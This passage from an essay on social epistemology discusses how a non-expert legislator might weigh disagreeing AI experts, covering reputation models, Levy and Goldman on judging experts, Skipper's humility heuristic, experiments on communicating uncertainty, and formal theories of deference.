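Huang compared this community with one in which the scientists still ranked one another but relied only on their own tosses. She ran each version hundreds of times, with 100 rounds per run. The scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate on average than those who listened to nobody. The link between being sought after and being accurate was also much weaker among them.

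What goes wrong is that the best early records belong mostly to scientists who have been lucky. Others adopt their opinions, including the mistakes, and soon nearly everyone thinks much the same. From then on even a long record can hardly separate good scientists from bad ones. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. It takes about 84 tosses before we can expect a scientist who predicts 0.70 to lead one who predicts 0.50 by twice the standard error of the difference in their scores. If the rival predicts 0.72, it takes about 8,400. (By that stage it also matters less who is best, because the others are nearly as good.)

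Of the two remedies Huang tried, waiting worked better. When the scientists consulted nobody for the first 50 rounds, listening to the best performers afterwards made them much more accurate. Having half of them choose at random whom to consult helped less, because that half sometimes listened to people who were usually wrong. Real scientists often cannot wait, because experiments are expensive and results come slowly.

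The model describes scientists who each have some evidence of their own, so it applies to the legislator only indirectly. It mainly gives her a reason to doubt a shortcut she might take, trusting whoever other researchers most admire. Huang also discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which scientists learn more gradually whom to consult, and the reliable ones do become the most consulted. The danger therefore depends on how fast reputations form and spread. The legislator should ask how many predictions a researcher's reputation rests on, and whether the researcher made them independently or after hearing what the field's leading figures thought.

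### Levy's objection

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman's five sources are the right things to look at, but objects that using them well already takes expertise. To know how much weight to give agreement among scientists, for instance, a novice has to know whether they reached their opinions independently enough. All scientists rely on one another, and how much they should do so varies by field, so only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on one another too much. Climate sceptics can cite impressive credentials on their side and accuse mainstream scientists of chasing grants. Levy thinks the accusation is wrong, but doubts that a novice who is really unsure could establish this for herself.

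Track records have the same problem. Levy notes that a driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Many claims about AI safety are similarly hard to check. If a company adds a safeguard on an expert's recommendation and nothing terrible happens, an outsider can't tell whether the safeguard prevented a disaster or was never needed.

Levy grants that some track records are easy to judge. He says he has little hope of understanding how a language model works but can see whether ChatGPT is working, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. This is true of breakdowns, but many failures are harder to spot. A chatbot can give unsafe medical advice in clear sentences, and the patient may need a doctor to recognize the danger.

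According to Levy, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities trusts the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts a group of dissidents trusts the people it gives prizes to. Both pay attention to credentials, so telling the second person to check them more carefully would achieve nothing. Her mistake was trusting the wrong institutions to begin with. If she tries to decide for herself whether a consensus is sound, she is judging a field in which she has no competence.

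Levy therefore wants to improve the conditions in which people trust. When societies became too large for buyers and sellers to know one another's reputations, regulation, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced that knowledge. He proposes looking for equivalents that would make genuine experts more visible than charlatans and help reliable news sources reach more people. He admits that this is hard without giving governments or companies a power they would be tempted to abuse.

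The best reply on Goldman's side is Simpson and Handfield's *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (2025), although it argues against Levy's earlier book *Bad Beliefs*, which defends relatively unquestioning deference to authorities. Simpson and Handfield also favour improving the conditions for trust, but they point out that somebody has to decide which experts and institutions deserve to be prominent, and those people cannot be experts in every field they deal with. Levy's proposal is therefore workable only if some non-experts can judge experts reasonably well.

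They give the example of a cult leader who announces that the world will end on a certain date. When the date passes, he explains, with a lot of difficult astronomy, that it will end a year later. A follower who can't find the error in the astronomy can still see that the leader is making excuses, and can reasonably stop believing him.

This reply works against anyone who thinks that novices cannot judge experts at all, but it helps the legislator less. Although novices can often rule out a bad expert, ranking two good ones is much harder for them. The cult leader made a dated prediction, and everyone could see that it failed. The legislator's two witnesses may both be competent and honest, and they may disagree about something that hasn't happened yet.

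Levy also argues that if track records could settle a lasting dispute, people would already have used them to settle it. That is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades. The argument looks weaker in AI, where new models appear every few months and people can check recent predictions against them, so there is regularly fresh evidence that nobody has had time to use. But the legislator can use this evidence only if someone wrote the predictions down beforehand and scored them all, including the embarrassing ones. Track records, Goldman's best source of evidence, therefore depend in AI on the kind of institution Levy wants to build.

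### What an AI expert is an expert in

An expert's record of being right about one kind of question may be weak evidence that they are reliable on another. Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Researchers tested this and found that the doses did not work. Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who judges questions in a field where he lacks the evidence or the skills to judge well. Trespassing is hardest to notice when a question belongs to several fields. The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, involves geology, climatology, oceanography and other fields.

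Many public questions about AI are mixed in this way. Whether it will put most accountants out of work depends on what models can do, what they cost to run, what the law allows and how employers behave. Someone who trains models has good evidence about the first two but may know no more about the others than a newspaper reader does. An economist has the opposite problem. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders can sometimes be justified in judging a question in another field, but only if they also have a good sense of when to defer to people in that field, and to which ones.

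An expert in one part of AI may know little about another. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. All knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to many arguments that AI could be catastrophic. The safety researchers knew such ideas better but were less familiar with some of the standard mathematics of machine learning.

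The respondents who knew least about safety ideas also worried least about catastrophe. Field takes this as a reason to explain the ideas better, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and people who find the ideas unconvincing have little reason to learn the vocabulary. The survey is also small. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Still, it shows that a legislator can't assume a distinguished machine learning researcher has examined the arguments about catastrophe, or that a safety researcher is a strong engineer. An expert who knows the arguments may also not be good at forecasting.

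Whether anyone is an expert on AI's long-run effects depends partly on how "expert" is defined. Ballantyne requires enough evidence about a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. In his view, an expert may still be wrong because the available evidence is misleading or the field's tools are unreliable. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. Grundmann also requires experts to be right often enough. He denies that the phrenologist Franz Gall was ever an expert, however many skulls he had studied, because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull. People who train and test models are experts at those tasks by either standard. People who have spent years studying how AI might transform or destroy society could meet Ballantyne's standard. Nobody can yet say whether they meet Grundmann's, because most of their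 predictions are about events still in the future.

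## Does admitting ignorance make an expert more believable?

A legislator who cannot check two AI researchers' track records can still notice which one is willing to say "I don't know". In *The Humility Heuristic*, Skipper proposes adding this willingness to Goldman's five sources of evidence about experts, with the slogan that people worth trusting admit to what they don't know. In one example, two doctors disagree about whether cannabis relieves depression, and one has admitted not knowing whether music helps people with epilepsy. Skipper thinks a patient should trust that doctor slightly more about cannabis, unless there are stronger reasons to prefer the other.

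If he is right, AI researchers' admission that nobody understands neural networks might be a reason to believe their other claims. That depends on what the claims are and why the researchers made the admission.

### The Humility Heuristic

Let $T_p$ mean that an adviser asserts $p$ outright, and let $H_q$ mean that the same adviser admits to not knowing whether $q$ is true. The heuristic is

$P(p \mid T_p, H_q) > P(p \mid T_p)$

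A listener should therefore be more confident in $p$ if the adviser asserts it and admits ignorance about $q$ than if the listener knows only that the adviser asserts it. The heuristic doesn't determine how much more confident the listener should be.

Skipper imagines a journalist asking a foreign minister two questions. The first is whether a certain country has weapons of mass destruction, and the minister replies that the government doesn't know enough to answer. The second is whether a certain policy would have a certain effect, and the minister says yes. A minister who was saying whatever suited her could have given a firm answer to the first question too. Her admission of ignorance makes it a little less likely that she is lying or talking carelessly, so her "yes" deserves a little more credence.

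Skipper proves that the heuristic is correct whenever three conditions hold. The first is that advisers who make the admission are less likely to assert $p$ when it is false:

$P(T_p \mid \neg p, H_q) < P(T_p \mid \neg p)$

The second is that the admission is not itself evidence against $p$:

$P(p \mid H_q) \geq P(p)$

The third is that the admission doesn't make the adviser less likely to assert $p$:

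$P(T_p \mid H_q) \geq P(T_p)$

Bayes' theorem shows why these are enough. The probability that the adviser is wrong, given both the assertion and the admission, is

$P(\neg p \mid T_p, H_q) = \frac{P(T_p \mid \neg p, H_q) \times P(\neg p \mid H_q)}{P(T_p \mid H_q)}$

The first condition makes the first term in the numerator smaller than in the same formula without $H_q$. The second keeps the other numerator term from growing, and the third keeps the denominator from shrinking, so the probability of error must go down.

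### The heuristic with numbers

Suppose that half of all advisers are careful and half are careless. (The numbers here and in the variations below are invented.) Both kinds assert $p$ 80% of the time when it is true. When it is false, careful advisers assert it 20% of the time and careless ones 60%, which averages 40%. A listener starts with a credence of 0.5 in $p$ and hears an adviser of unknown kind assert it. Her credence should rise to

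$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$

Now suppose that careful advisers always admit to not knowing $q$ and careless ones never do. If the adviser makes the admission, the listener can replace the 0.4 with 0.2:

$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$

If an adviser has the chance to admit ignorance and doesn't, the listener should replace the 0.4 with 0.6, and her credence rises only to 0.57.

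The third condition fails in this example. Advisers in general assert $p$ 60% of the time, but those who admit ignorance assert it only 50% of the time, because they make fewer false assertions. Skipper's conditions are jointly sufficient but none is necessary, and the conclusion still holds here because the numerator in the formula for the probability of error halves, from 0.20 to 0.10, while the denominator falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. Skipper notes that people who admit ignorance may be more reluctant to assert anything, and that this does not harm the heuristic.

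### When the admission counts against the claim

Skipper means this as a rule of thumb, and he describes several exceptions. Someone might lie only about certain subjects. A friend who prides himself on knowing nineteenth-century technology may admit that he can't name the president of Switzerland but still bluff about who invented the light bulb. Another friend might say that Paris is the capital of France but admit to not knowing the capital of Italy. Hardly anyone knows the first and not the second, so the listener should suspect that the friend is confused or joking. A researcher would raise similar doubts if she said that a model had solved a set of problems without having seen the answers, and then admitted that she didn't know what was in its training data.

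The exception that matters most for AI is an admission that is itself evidence against the claim. Skipper's version is a friend who would have heard $q$ from somebody if $p$ were true, so that his not knowing $q$ suggests that $p$ is false. An admission can also remove a reason for believing $p$. Suppose that the main support for $p$ would have come from a mechanism, and the adviser says that she doesn't know the mechanism. If this lowers the listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.3 before he takes her assertion into account, the assertion brings it up to

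$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$

This is less than the 0.67 he would have reached from the assertion alone. The adviser is just as careful as before, and her assertion still raises his confidence considerably, but the admission has lowered his confidence in the claim more than it has raised it. With these numbers, if the admission lowers his credence below the break-even point of one third, he ends up less confident than if he had never heard it.

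If a researcher says that a model passed a certain test and that nobody understands how, the admission doesn't weaken her claim. Her evidence is the model's recorded answers, which would be the same if she understood the model perfectly. A listener can count the admission slightly in her favour, as a sign of honesty. If she makes the same admission but claims that the model is safe, she is extrapolating to requests nobody has tried, and the admission removes one of the best grounds for doing so. It may still show that she is honest, but the listener may well believe her less, with good reason.

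The drop applies only to listeners who had assumed that the developers understood their models. Someone who already knew that the developers didn't has made the adjustment, and shouldn't make it again each time a researcher repeats the point.

The heuristic also covers only outright assertions. Skipper excludes hedged statements such as "I believe she's going to make it, but I might be wrong", because the speaker commits to less and the listener has less reason to believe the claim. Many statements about AI risk are hedged like this. How far to follow an expert who doubts their own judgement is a separate problem with formal rules.

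### Admissions that cost nothing

In the numerical example, only careful advisers admitted ignorance. The heuristic is much weaker if careless advisers do it too. If 90% of careful advisers and 60% of careless ones admit ignorance, the listener's credence rises to 0.69 instead of 0.80. If both kinds admit it equally often, credence stays at 0.67 because the admission adds no information.

People sometimes admit ignorance because they have no choice. In Skipper's example, a French teacher asks a pupil to translate a sentence, and the pupil has to admit that he can't. This is no evidence that he would be honest if he could hide his ignorance. AI researchers are now in much the same position about neural networks in general. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published admissions that they don't fully understand these systems, so most of the field would disagree with a researcher who claimed to.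 Saying "nobody knows how these models work" therefore does little to distinguish a careful researcher from a careless one.

Experts can also gain from admitting ignorance. Skipper imagines a corrupt politician who wants to help the oil industry. He expresses humility about whether free education improves public health, hoping that the public will then trust him about fossil fuels and the climate. In AI, the admission can advertise the product, because a system that its own makers cannot understand sounds powerful. Pachocki called his essay on the subject *An Alien Mind*, and a company looking for investors loses little by describing its product that way. Amodei's admission came in an essay calling for more research on the insides of models, which is work Anthropic is known for.

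The admission can be true even if the speaker has a commercial motive for making it. Bengio and colleagues, who were not selling a model, agree with the companies about much of what is not understood. But a listener who suspects a commercial motive should accept the admission only as a true statement about neural networks, not as evidence of the speaker's character.

Skipper responds to the worry about exploitation by pointing out that people can exploit other good rules of thumb too. For example, a layperson is right to trust an expert whom other experts praise, even though someone could bribe those other experts. He grants that a listener who has no reason to suspect the trick has no obvious defence against it. His answer works for ordinary conversation, but it is less reassuring when a few large companies repeatedly make the same admission to the public and can see how the public responds.

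Admissions that could make the speaker look bad are better evidence of honesty. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to say that they had relied on often unreliable AI agents, and saying so made their report look weaker. The admission gives readers good reason to think the investigators are honest, but also to be less confident in any finding that depended on those agents. The legislator could ask each of her two witnesses what their safety tests would have missed. A specific answer would be more useful than a general remark about the mystery of neural networks, because it could embarrass the witness's employer and she could ask the other witness about it.

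### How people react when scientists don't understand something

In four online experiments, published as *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb studied how listeners actually respond. They invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, and described them briefly without explaining them. Some descriptions said that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others said that they did not. Participants then rated how well they themselves understood it.

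*Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (Brown University, 2016) reports two experiments on how well people feel they understand a phenomenon. In the first, 69 people rated their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they didn't, though nobody had received an explanation in either case. The second experiment, with 106 people, added phenomena that scientists understood but the government kept secret. The ratings were 1.93 for open knowledge, 1.77 for secret knowledge and 1.63 for no knowledge, so the scientists' understanding mattered mainly when people could in principle access it.

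In their third experiment, Sloman and Rabb told some of their 244 participants that phenomena of this kind were easy to understand and others that they were hard. The effect was much the same for both groups. This did not fit the explanation that participants felt pressure to claim they understood what others did, or that they were rating how easy the phenomenon was to understand. In the fourth experiment, 257 people read even shorter descriptions with a reminder that a description is not an explanation. The effect shrank but remained, at 2.10 against 1.90. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found the same pattern in China, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

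The effect is small, and it concerns people's sense of their own understanding, not their trust in scientists. But it suggests one benefit of the AI companies' admission. If the public assumed that engineers understood chatbots, many people would probably feel, mistakenly, that they understood chatbots slightly better themselves.

Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, repeated the experiment with 291 people and also asked whether they believed that the phenomenon existed. Belief scores, based on each person's answers to two stories, were 3.13 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 2.73 when they didn't. Trust scores fell by the same amount, from 3.20 to 2.80. The source of the story, a local newspaper or an academic journal, made no detectable difference.

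Some of that drop is reasonable. One story was about a desert stone that turns to liquid when it touches water, and a known mechanism would make that easier to believe. But a person who applied the same habit to AI would wrongly doubt well-run tests. Jones and Haga also ran a mock court hearing with 396 people. Participants found an expert witness more credible, and gave the testimony more weight, when the expert claimed to understand the science. A bare claim to understand something is as easy to make as a bare admission of ignorance, so jurors should be wary of both.

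### Humble scientists and uncertain numbers

Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, ran the closest tests of Skipper's slogan. In one experiment, 317 people read about an invented scientist, Susan Moore, who was studying treatments for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague said Moore was not afraid to admit when she didn't yet know something. In the arrogant version, the colleague said she was not afraid to assert what she knew. On a seven-point scale, readers rated Moore's trustworthiness at 6.43 in the humble version, 5.62 in the arrogant version, and 6.17 in a neutral version that mentioned neither trait. The difference between the humble and neutral versions was small enough to be due to chance.

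In a second experiment, about an invented psychologist, the humble version scored 6.46, the neutral version 5.98 and the arrogant version 5.33. Humility clearly raised the score, but arrogance still lowered it more. In both experiments, it was mostly other people, rather than the scientist herself, who vouched for the scientist's humility.

Koetke and colleagues then tested what happens when scientists do the talking. They showed 679 people one of four interviews with a scientist who had found that taking a break from social media was good for people. The scientist expressed personal humility, described the limits of the methods, described the limits of the results, or did none of these. Trust in the scientist hardly differed, possibly because it was already above 6 out of 7 in every version. Belief in the research did differ:

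| What the scientist said | Belief in the research (average) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about humility or limits | 5.39 |
| Personal humility, such as having changed her mind | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 4.89 |

Koetke and colleagues say that the two lower figures show the admissions backfiring. That is fair as advice on winning people over, but it seems wrong as a judgement on the readers, because someone who learns that a finding has limits should usually believe it less. These readers kept their opinion of the scientist and lowered their opinion of the finding. Someone who hears that a model has passed its safety tests but nobody knows why should respond in much the same way.

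Other experiments attached uncertainty to a single number. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave people short news reports, for example that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across four experiments with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and trust in its source by a negligible 0.03. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. Among 1,531 readers of the live BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust in either the number or the statisticians.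 In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found with more than 10,000 people that a range around COVID-19 statistics might slightly lower trust in the number but did not change trust in the source.

van der Bles and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. One of their results is harder to defend. When they halved the range or doubled it, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. Readers noticed that there was uncertainty but took little account of how much, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. Many non-experts probably hear "we do not fully understand our models" in the same way, although it matters a great deal whether the gap in understanding is small or enormous.

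Newer reviews find that admitting uncertainty has an average effect close to zero on trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies, 23 of which showed no effect, and found no overall effect. They warn that most studies used fictional communicators, and that some compared admitting uncertainty with expressing certainty, while others compared it with not mentioning uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by only 0.09 standard deviations.

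An average effect near zero can result from opposite effects that cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes earlier work in which admitting uncertainty made a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that reactions to uncertainty depend on whether the evidence fits the reader's existing beliefs. But van der Bles and colleagues had earlier tested for a similar effect with immigration figures and found that people for and against immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way, so the question is not settled.

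Almost all of these experiments are about uncertain numbers or humble people, whereas AI researchers are admitting that they lack an explanation. That admission is closer to what *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* calls indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind a claim. The paper reports that little is known about how people react to it. The experiments also measure trust within minutes, but *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues that looked further ahead. People read a government message about COVID-19 vaccines and later learned that the vaccines worked less well than it had stated. Trust in the government's representative fell, but less among those whose first message had admitted uncertainty.

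Charlotte Dries, who led two of the studies above, said in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that society should aim to increase trustworthiness rather than trust. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, she said that trust is valuable only when it is placed in trustworthy people. The vaccine study shows how people can trust a source more without it being more trustworthy. An AI company that has said for years that it can't fully predict its models will probably keep more of the public's trust after an accident than one that promised they were safe, even if it did no more to prevent the accident.

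## How far should one follow an expert who doubts their own judgement?

Skipper's heuristic applies to experts who assert things outright. AI researchers more often give a probability and add that colleagues they respect would give a different one. Suppose a researcher tells a legislator that there is a 60% chance that software agents will handle most benefit claims within three years, then says that she may not be the best person to ask. She is a modest expert, meaning one who is not certain that her own opinions deserve to be followed. It isn't obvious whether, given her doubt, the legislator should adopt her 60% estimate or move only part of the way towards it.

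### Copying the expert's credence

The simplest rule for such cases is called Reflection. Let $\pi$ stand for the listener's credences and $P$ for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. The rule is

$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho$

A listener who learns that the expert's credences are $\rho$ should therefore adopt them. If the expert is 70% confident of rain, the listener should be too.

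*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rule, Reflection, becomes inconsistent when the expert may be modest, meaning unsure of being the expert. Suppose that Maya and Tom both study AI, and "the expert" means whichever of them is the better judge. In this invented example, Maya has a credence of 0.7 that she is the better judge and 0.3 that Tom is. Their credences differ, so a listener who learns that the expert's credences are Maya's must be certain that Maya is the expert. But Reflection also has him adopt all of Maya's credences, including her 0.7 that she is the expert. He can't have credences of 1 and 0.7 in the same claim. Any figure below 1 leads to the same contradiction, so a listener can obey Reflection only if he is sure that the expert has no such doubts. That would stop people from deferring to many of the experts they sensibly defer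 to.

A popular repair is called New Reflection:

$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho)$

Here the listener adopts the credences that the expert would have if she too learned that she was the expert. Maya would then be certain that she was the expert, so the contradiction disappears. The reasoning behind this repair is good, because finding out who the expert is gives the listener information that the expert lacked, and he should allow for it.

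New Reflection is too weak because it hardly limits what the listener may think of the expert's opinions as they stand. Dorst and colleagues give an example with two possible worlds, $a$ and $b$. The expert has a credence of only 0.2 in whichever world is actual, and the listener is 50-50. If he learns that the expert's credences are the ones she has in $a$, he can work out that $a$ is actual, and the expert would conclude the same if she learned it. Their credences match, so he obeys New Reflection. Yet he knows in advance that she favours the wrong world. If she places a one-dollar bet for him on which world is actual, he is certain to lose the dollar, whereas he would break even on average by betting for himself. Few real experts are this perverse, but a rule of deference that the listener can satisfy in this case is incomplete.

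### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring that her opinions make one's decisions. They compare it to giving her power of attorney. The listener's own aims still determine what each outcome is worth, and the expert supplies the probabilities. If $S$ is the policy of letting her credences choose, and $O$ is any option that the listener could pick for himself, he defers to her when

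$E_\pi(S) \geq E_\pi(O)$

for every decision he might face, where $E_\pi$ is the average payoff he expects. They call this condition Value.

In their main example, the listener is again 50-50 between two worlds, $a$ and $b$. The expert's credence in the true world is 0.9 if it is $a$ and 0.8 if it is $b$. Suppose a bet wins $w$ dollars if $a$ is actual and loses $l$ dollars if $b$ is. When $l$ is less than a quarter of $w$, the expert would accept in either world, and so would the listener. When $l$ is more than nine times $w$, both would refuse. Between those limits, the expert accepts only if $a$ is actual, so a listener who lets her decide wins $w$ half the time and never loses. On his own, he would either refuse and win nothing, or accept and lose $l$ half the time. Bets on $b$ work the same way with different limits, so the listener never does worse by letting the expert decide and often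 does better.

He still doesn't copy her. If he learns that her credence in $a$ is 0.9, he knows that $a$ is actual and moves to 1. The rule that describes how he responds is called Total Trust:

$E_\pi(X \mid E(X) \geq t) \geq t$

A listener who learns that the expert's estimate $E(X)$ of an uncertain quantity $X$ is at least $t$ should also estimate $X$ to be at least $t$. This holds for any threshold $t$ and any uncertain quantity, such as the payoff of a bet or the number of people an accident would harm. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is a credence. The listener who moves to 1 on learning that the expert is at 0.9 satisfies the rule. The expert who gives the true world a credence of 0.2 fails it, because learning that her credence in $a$ is at least 0.8 would show the listener that $a$ is false. Maya's case causes no contradiction under this rule, since 1 is at least 0.7.

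Dorst and colleagues prove that Value and Total Trust are equivalent. One half of the proof shows that a listener who violates Total Trust also violates Value. Suppose the listener would think a gamble worth only $8 even after learning that the expert values it at $10 or more. Offer a choice between the gamble and a certain sum just under $10. The expert will choose the gamble exactly when she values it at $10 or more, and in those cases the listener thinks it is worth only $8, so he would rather take the money than let her decide.

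They also prove that both conditions are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if people always expect their own estimate to score better on it than any other particular estimate. Expecting the expert to do better on one popular measure, such as squared error, is not enough. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a shorter proof of the equivalence that treats accuracy on all quantities at once.

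A listener can also trust an expert on every yes-or-no question and still expect to lose by taking the bets she would take. In another of Dorst and colleagues' examples, the listener gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. On any yes-or-no question about them, learning that the expert is confident would make him confident too. Suppose a gamble wins 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert would accept it whichever of her possible credences she turns out to have, but by the listener's probabilities it loses 0.26 on average. This matters for policy because most decisions about AI depend on amounts, such as how many jobs are lost or how much damage an attack does.

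On this theory, a modest expert deserves this kind of deference only if her credences are a weighted average of what she would think if she knew that she was the expert and what the other possible experts think. The credence of 0.9 in $a$, for example, is an average of 1, with a weight of seven-eighths, and the 0.2 that the expert would have in the other world, with a weight of one-eighth. Such an expert has already allowed for her doubts by moving towards the people who might know better, so a listener who lowers her figure further because of her modesty counts it twice. If the researcher's 60% already allows for the chance that her colleagues are right, her remark about not being the best person to ask is no reason to go lower. But some people give a first impression and mention the doubt separately, as in "my model comes out at 60%, but I don't put much faith in my model". The legislator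 should then ask the researcher what figure she would bet on.

An expert who makes the decision, rather than only supplying probabilities, brings in their own aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. In one example, a client can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 dollars with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 dollars on average. If an adviser who shared her aims and knew one of the amounts that was not in the box decided for her, she would get about 2.33. The adviser in the example has this knowledge, but opening the box is worth either 4 dollars more or 3 dollars less to him than to her, with equal probability. When he decides, she gets about 1.92, because she loses more from his different aims than she gains from his knowledge.

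Herrmann and colleagues prove that someone who would hand over every decision to an adviser must think the adviser's values almost match her own. She can still reasonably hand over particular kinds of decision to someone whose values differ a lot, as people do with financial advisers whose fees they dislike. A legislator can therefore use a company researcher's probabilities about a new model without letting the researcher decide whether to release it, if she has reason to think the researcher reports them honestly.

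### Trusting a forecaster about rain and nothing else

Hardly anyone deserves deference on every question. Local deference means deferring to someone on some questions and not on others, and *Local Trust*, a blog post based on Dorst and colleagues' paper, illustrates it with an invented weather forecaster. Over 60 days, her record would look like this:

| Forecast of rain | Number of days | Days with rain |
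|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

It rains on 24 of the 60 days, so a listener who hasn't heard the forecast should have a credence of 40% in rain. When he hears "75%", he should move to 70%, because it rained on 14 of those 20 days. He therefore breaks Reflection, even if the forecaster has no doubts about herself. But he satisfies Total Trust about rain. If he learns only that her forecast is at least 75%, his credence should be 18 out of 24, or exactly 75%. If he learns only that it is at most 25%, his credence should fall to 6 out of 36, or about 17%.

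Suppose that every day someone offers him a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%. Without a forecast, he would always refuse and make nothing. If he lets the forecaster decide, she accepts on 24 days, wins on 18 and loses on 6, and he makes $72. If he instead corrects her 75% forecasts to 70%, he bets only on the four days when she is certain, and makes $112. Following her is better here than ignoring her, but correcting her forecasts is better still. The correction changes his choices only for bets with a break-even point between 70% and 75%.

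The listener's correction can also raise an expert's stated confidence. An expert might only ever give probabilities of 40% or 60%, yet always be on the right side of 50%. A listener who knew this should let her choose which side he bets on, but he should treat her 60% as certainty. Some cautious researchers may be like this, and a non-expert who took their figures literally would learn too little from them.

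The listener can trust the forecaster here without satisfying Reflection because his trust is local. If she had to handle every possible decision, some would be bets on rain that are called off unless she says 75%. He would want to decide those bets himself, because he knows her figure is too high on those days. Dorst and colleagues prove that locally trusting someone's estimates still amounts to expecting them to be more accurate than one's own. They suspect, but have not proved, that it always comes with a willingness to let that person make the decisions on that subject.

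An AI researcher can deserve the same kind of trust when she forecasts test results. Suppose she says the next model has a 75% chance of passing a certain programming test, and about 70% of her past 75% forecasts have come true. The legislator could let her make any decision that depends only on the result, such as whether to start preparing a harder test now. If the legislator makes the decision herself, she should use 70%. The researcher's record on tests gives the legislator no reason to defer to her about how society will respond to AI.

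Many decisions depend on both kinds of question, and the legislator can separate the two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she is considering a retraining scheme for bookkeepers. The researcher gives a probability of 0.8 that models will do routine bookkeeping reliably within two years, and 0.6 that they will do so and most bookkeepers will lose their jobs as a result. A labour economist puts the chance of job losses on that scale at 0.3 if the models become reliable. The legislator can multiply the researcher's 0.8 by the economist's 0.3 to get 0.24. This is far below the researcher's 0.6, even though the legislator has deferred completely to the researcher in her own field.

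### Whether an expert's word replaces other reasons

A listener who corrects 75% to 70% is still using his own knowledge. Some philosophers think that people should stop doing this once they have recognised an authority. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, says that a reason for a belief is something a conscientious and self-reflective person would treat as a sign that the belief is true. She holds that an authority's word should replace a person's other reasons about the matter rather than be added to them. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with one of Zagzebski's examples, a driver who accepts the authority of the law and stops at a red light because the law requires it. He may be in a hurry and he may fear a fine, but he doesn't weigh these reasons against each other. Keren (2014), in *Trust and belief*, argues that reasons for trusting someone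 also replace other reasons.

The best argument for replacement comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an authority is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson on 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the authority will be right on 27 of those. If the layperson sometimes sides with himself in these disagreements, he will usually swap a right answer for a wrong one. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time and are right on about 62.5% of flashes, while rats choose green every time and are right on 75%.

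Lackey replies that this shows at most that people should follow the authority, not that their other reasons should stop counting. Someone who considered all his reasons but always gave the authority's word the most weight would do just as well as the rats. He could do even better by following the authority except when he was certain that the authority was wrong. This works only if he can spot some of the authority's mistakes. A layperson usually can't, but any patient could tell that a prescription for 4,000 pills an hour was a mistake.

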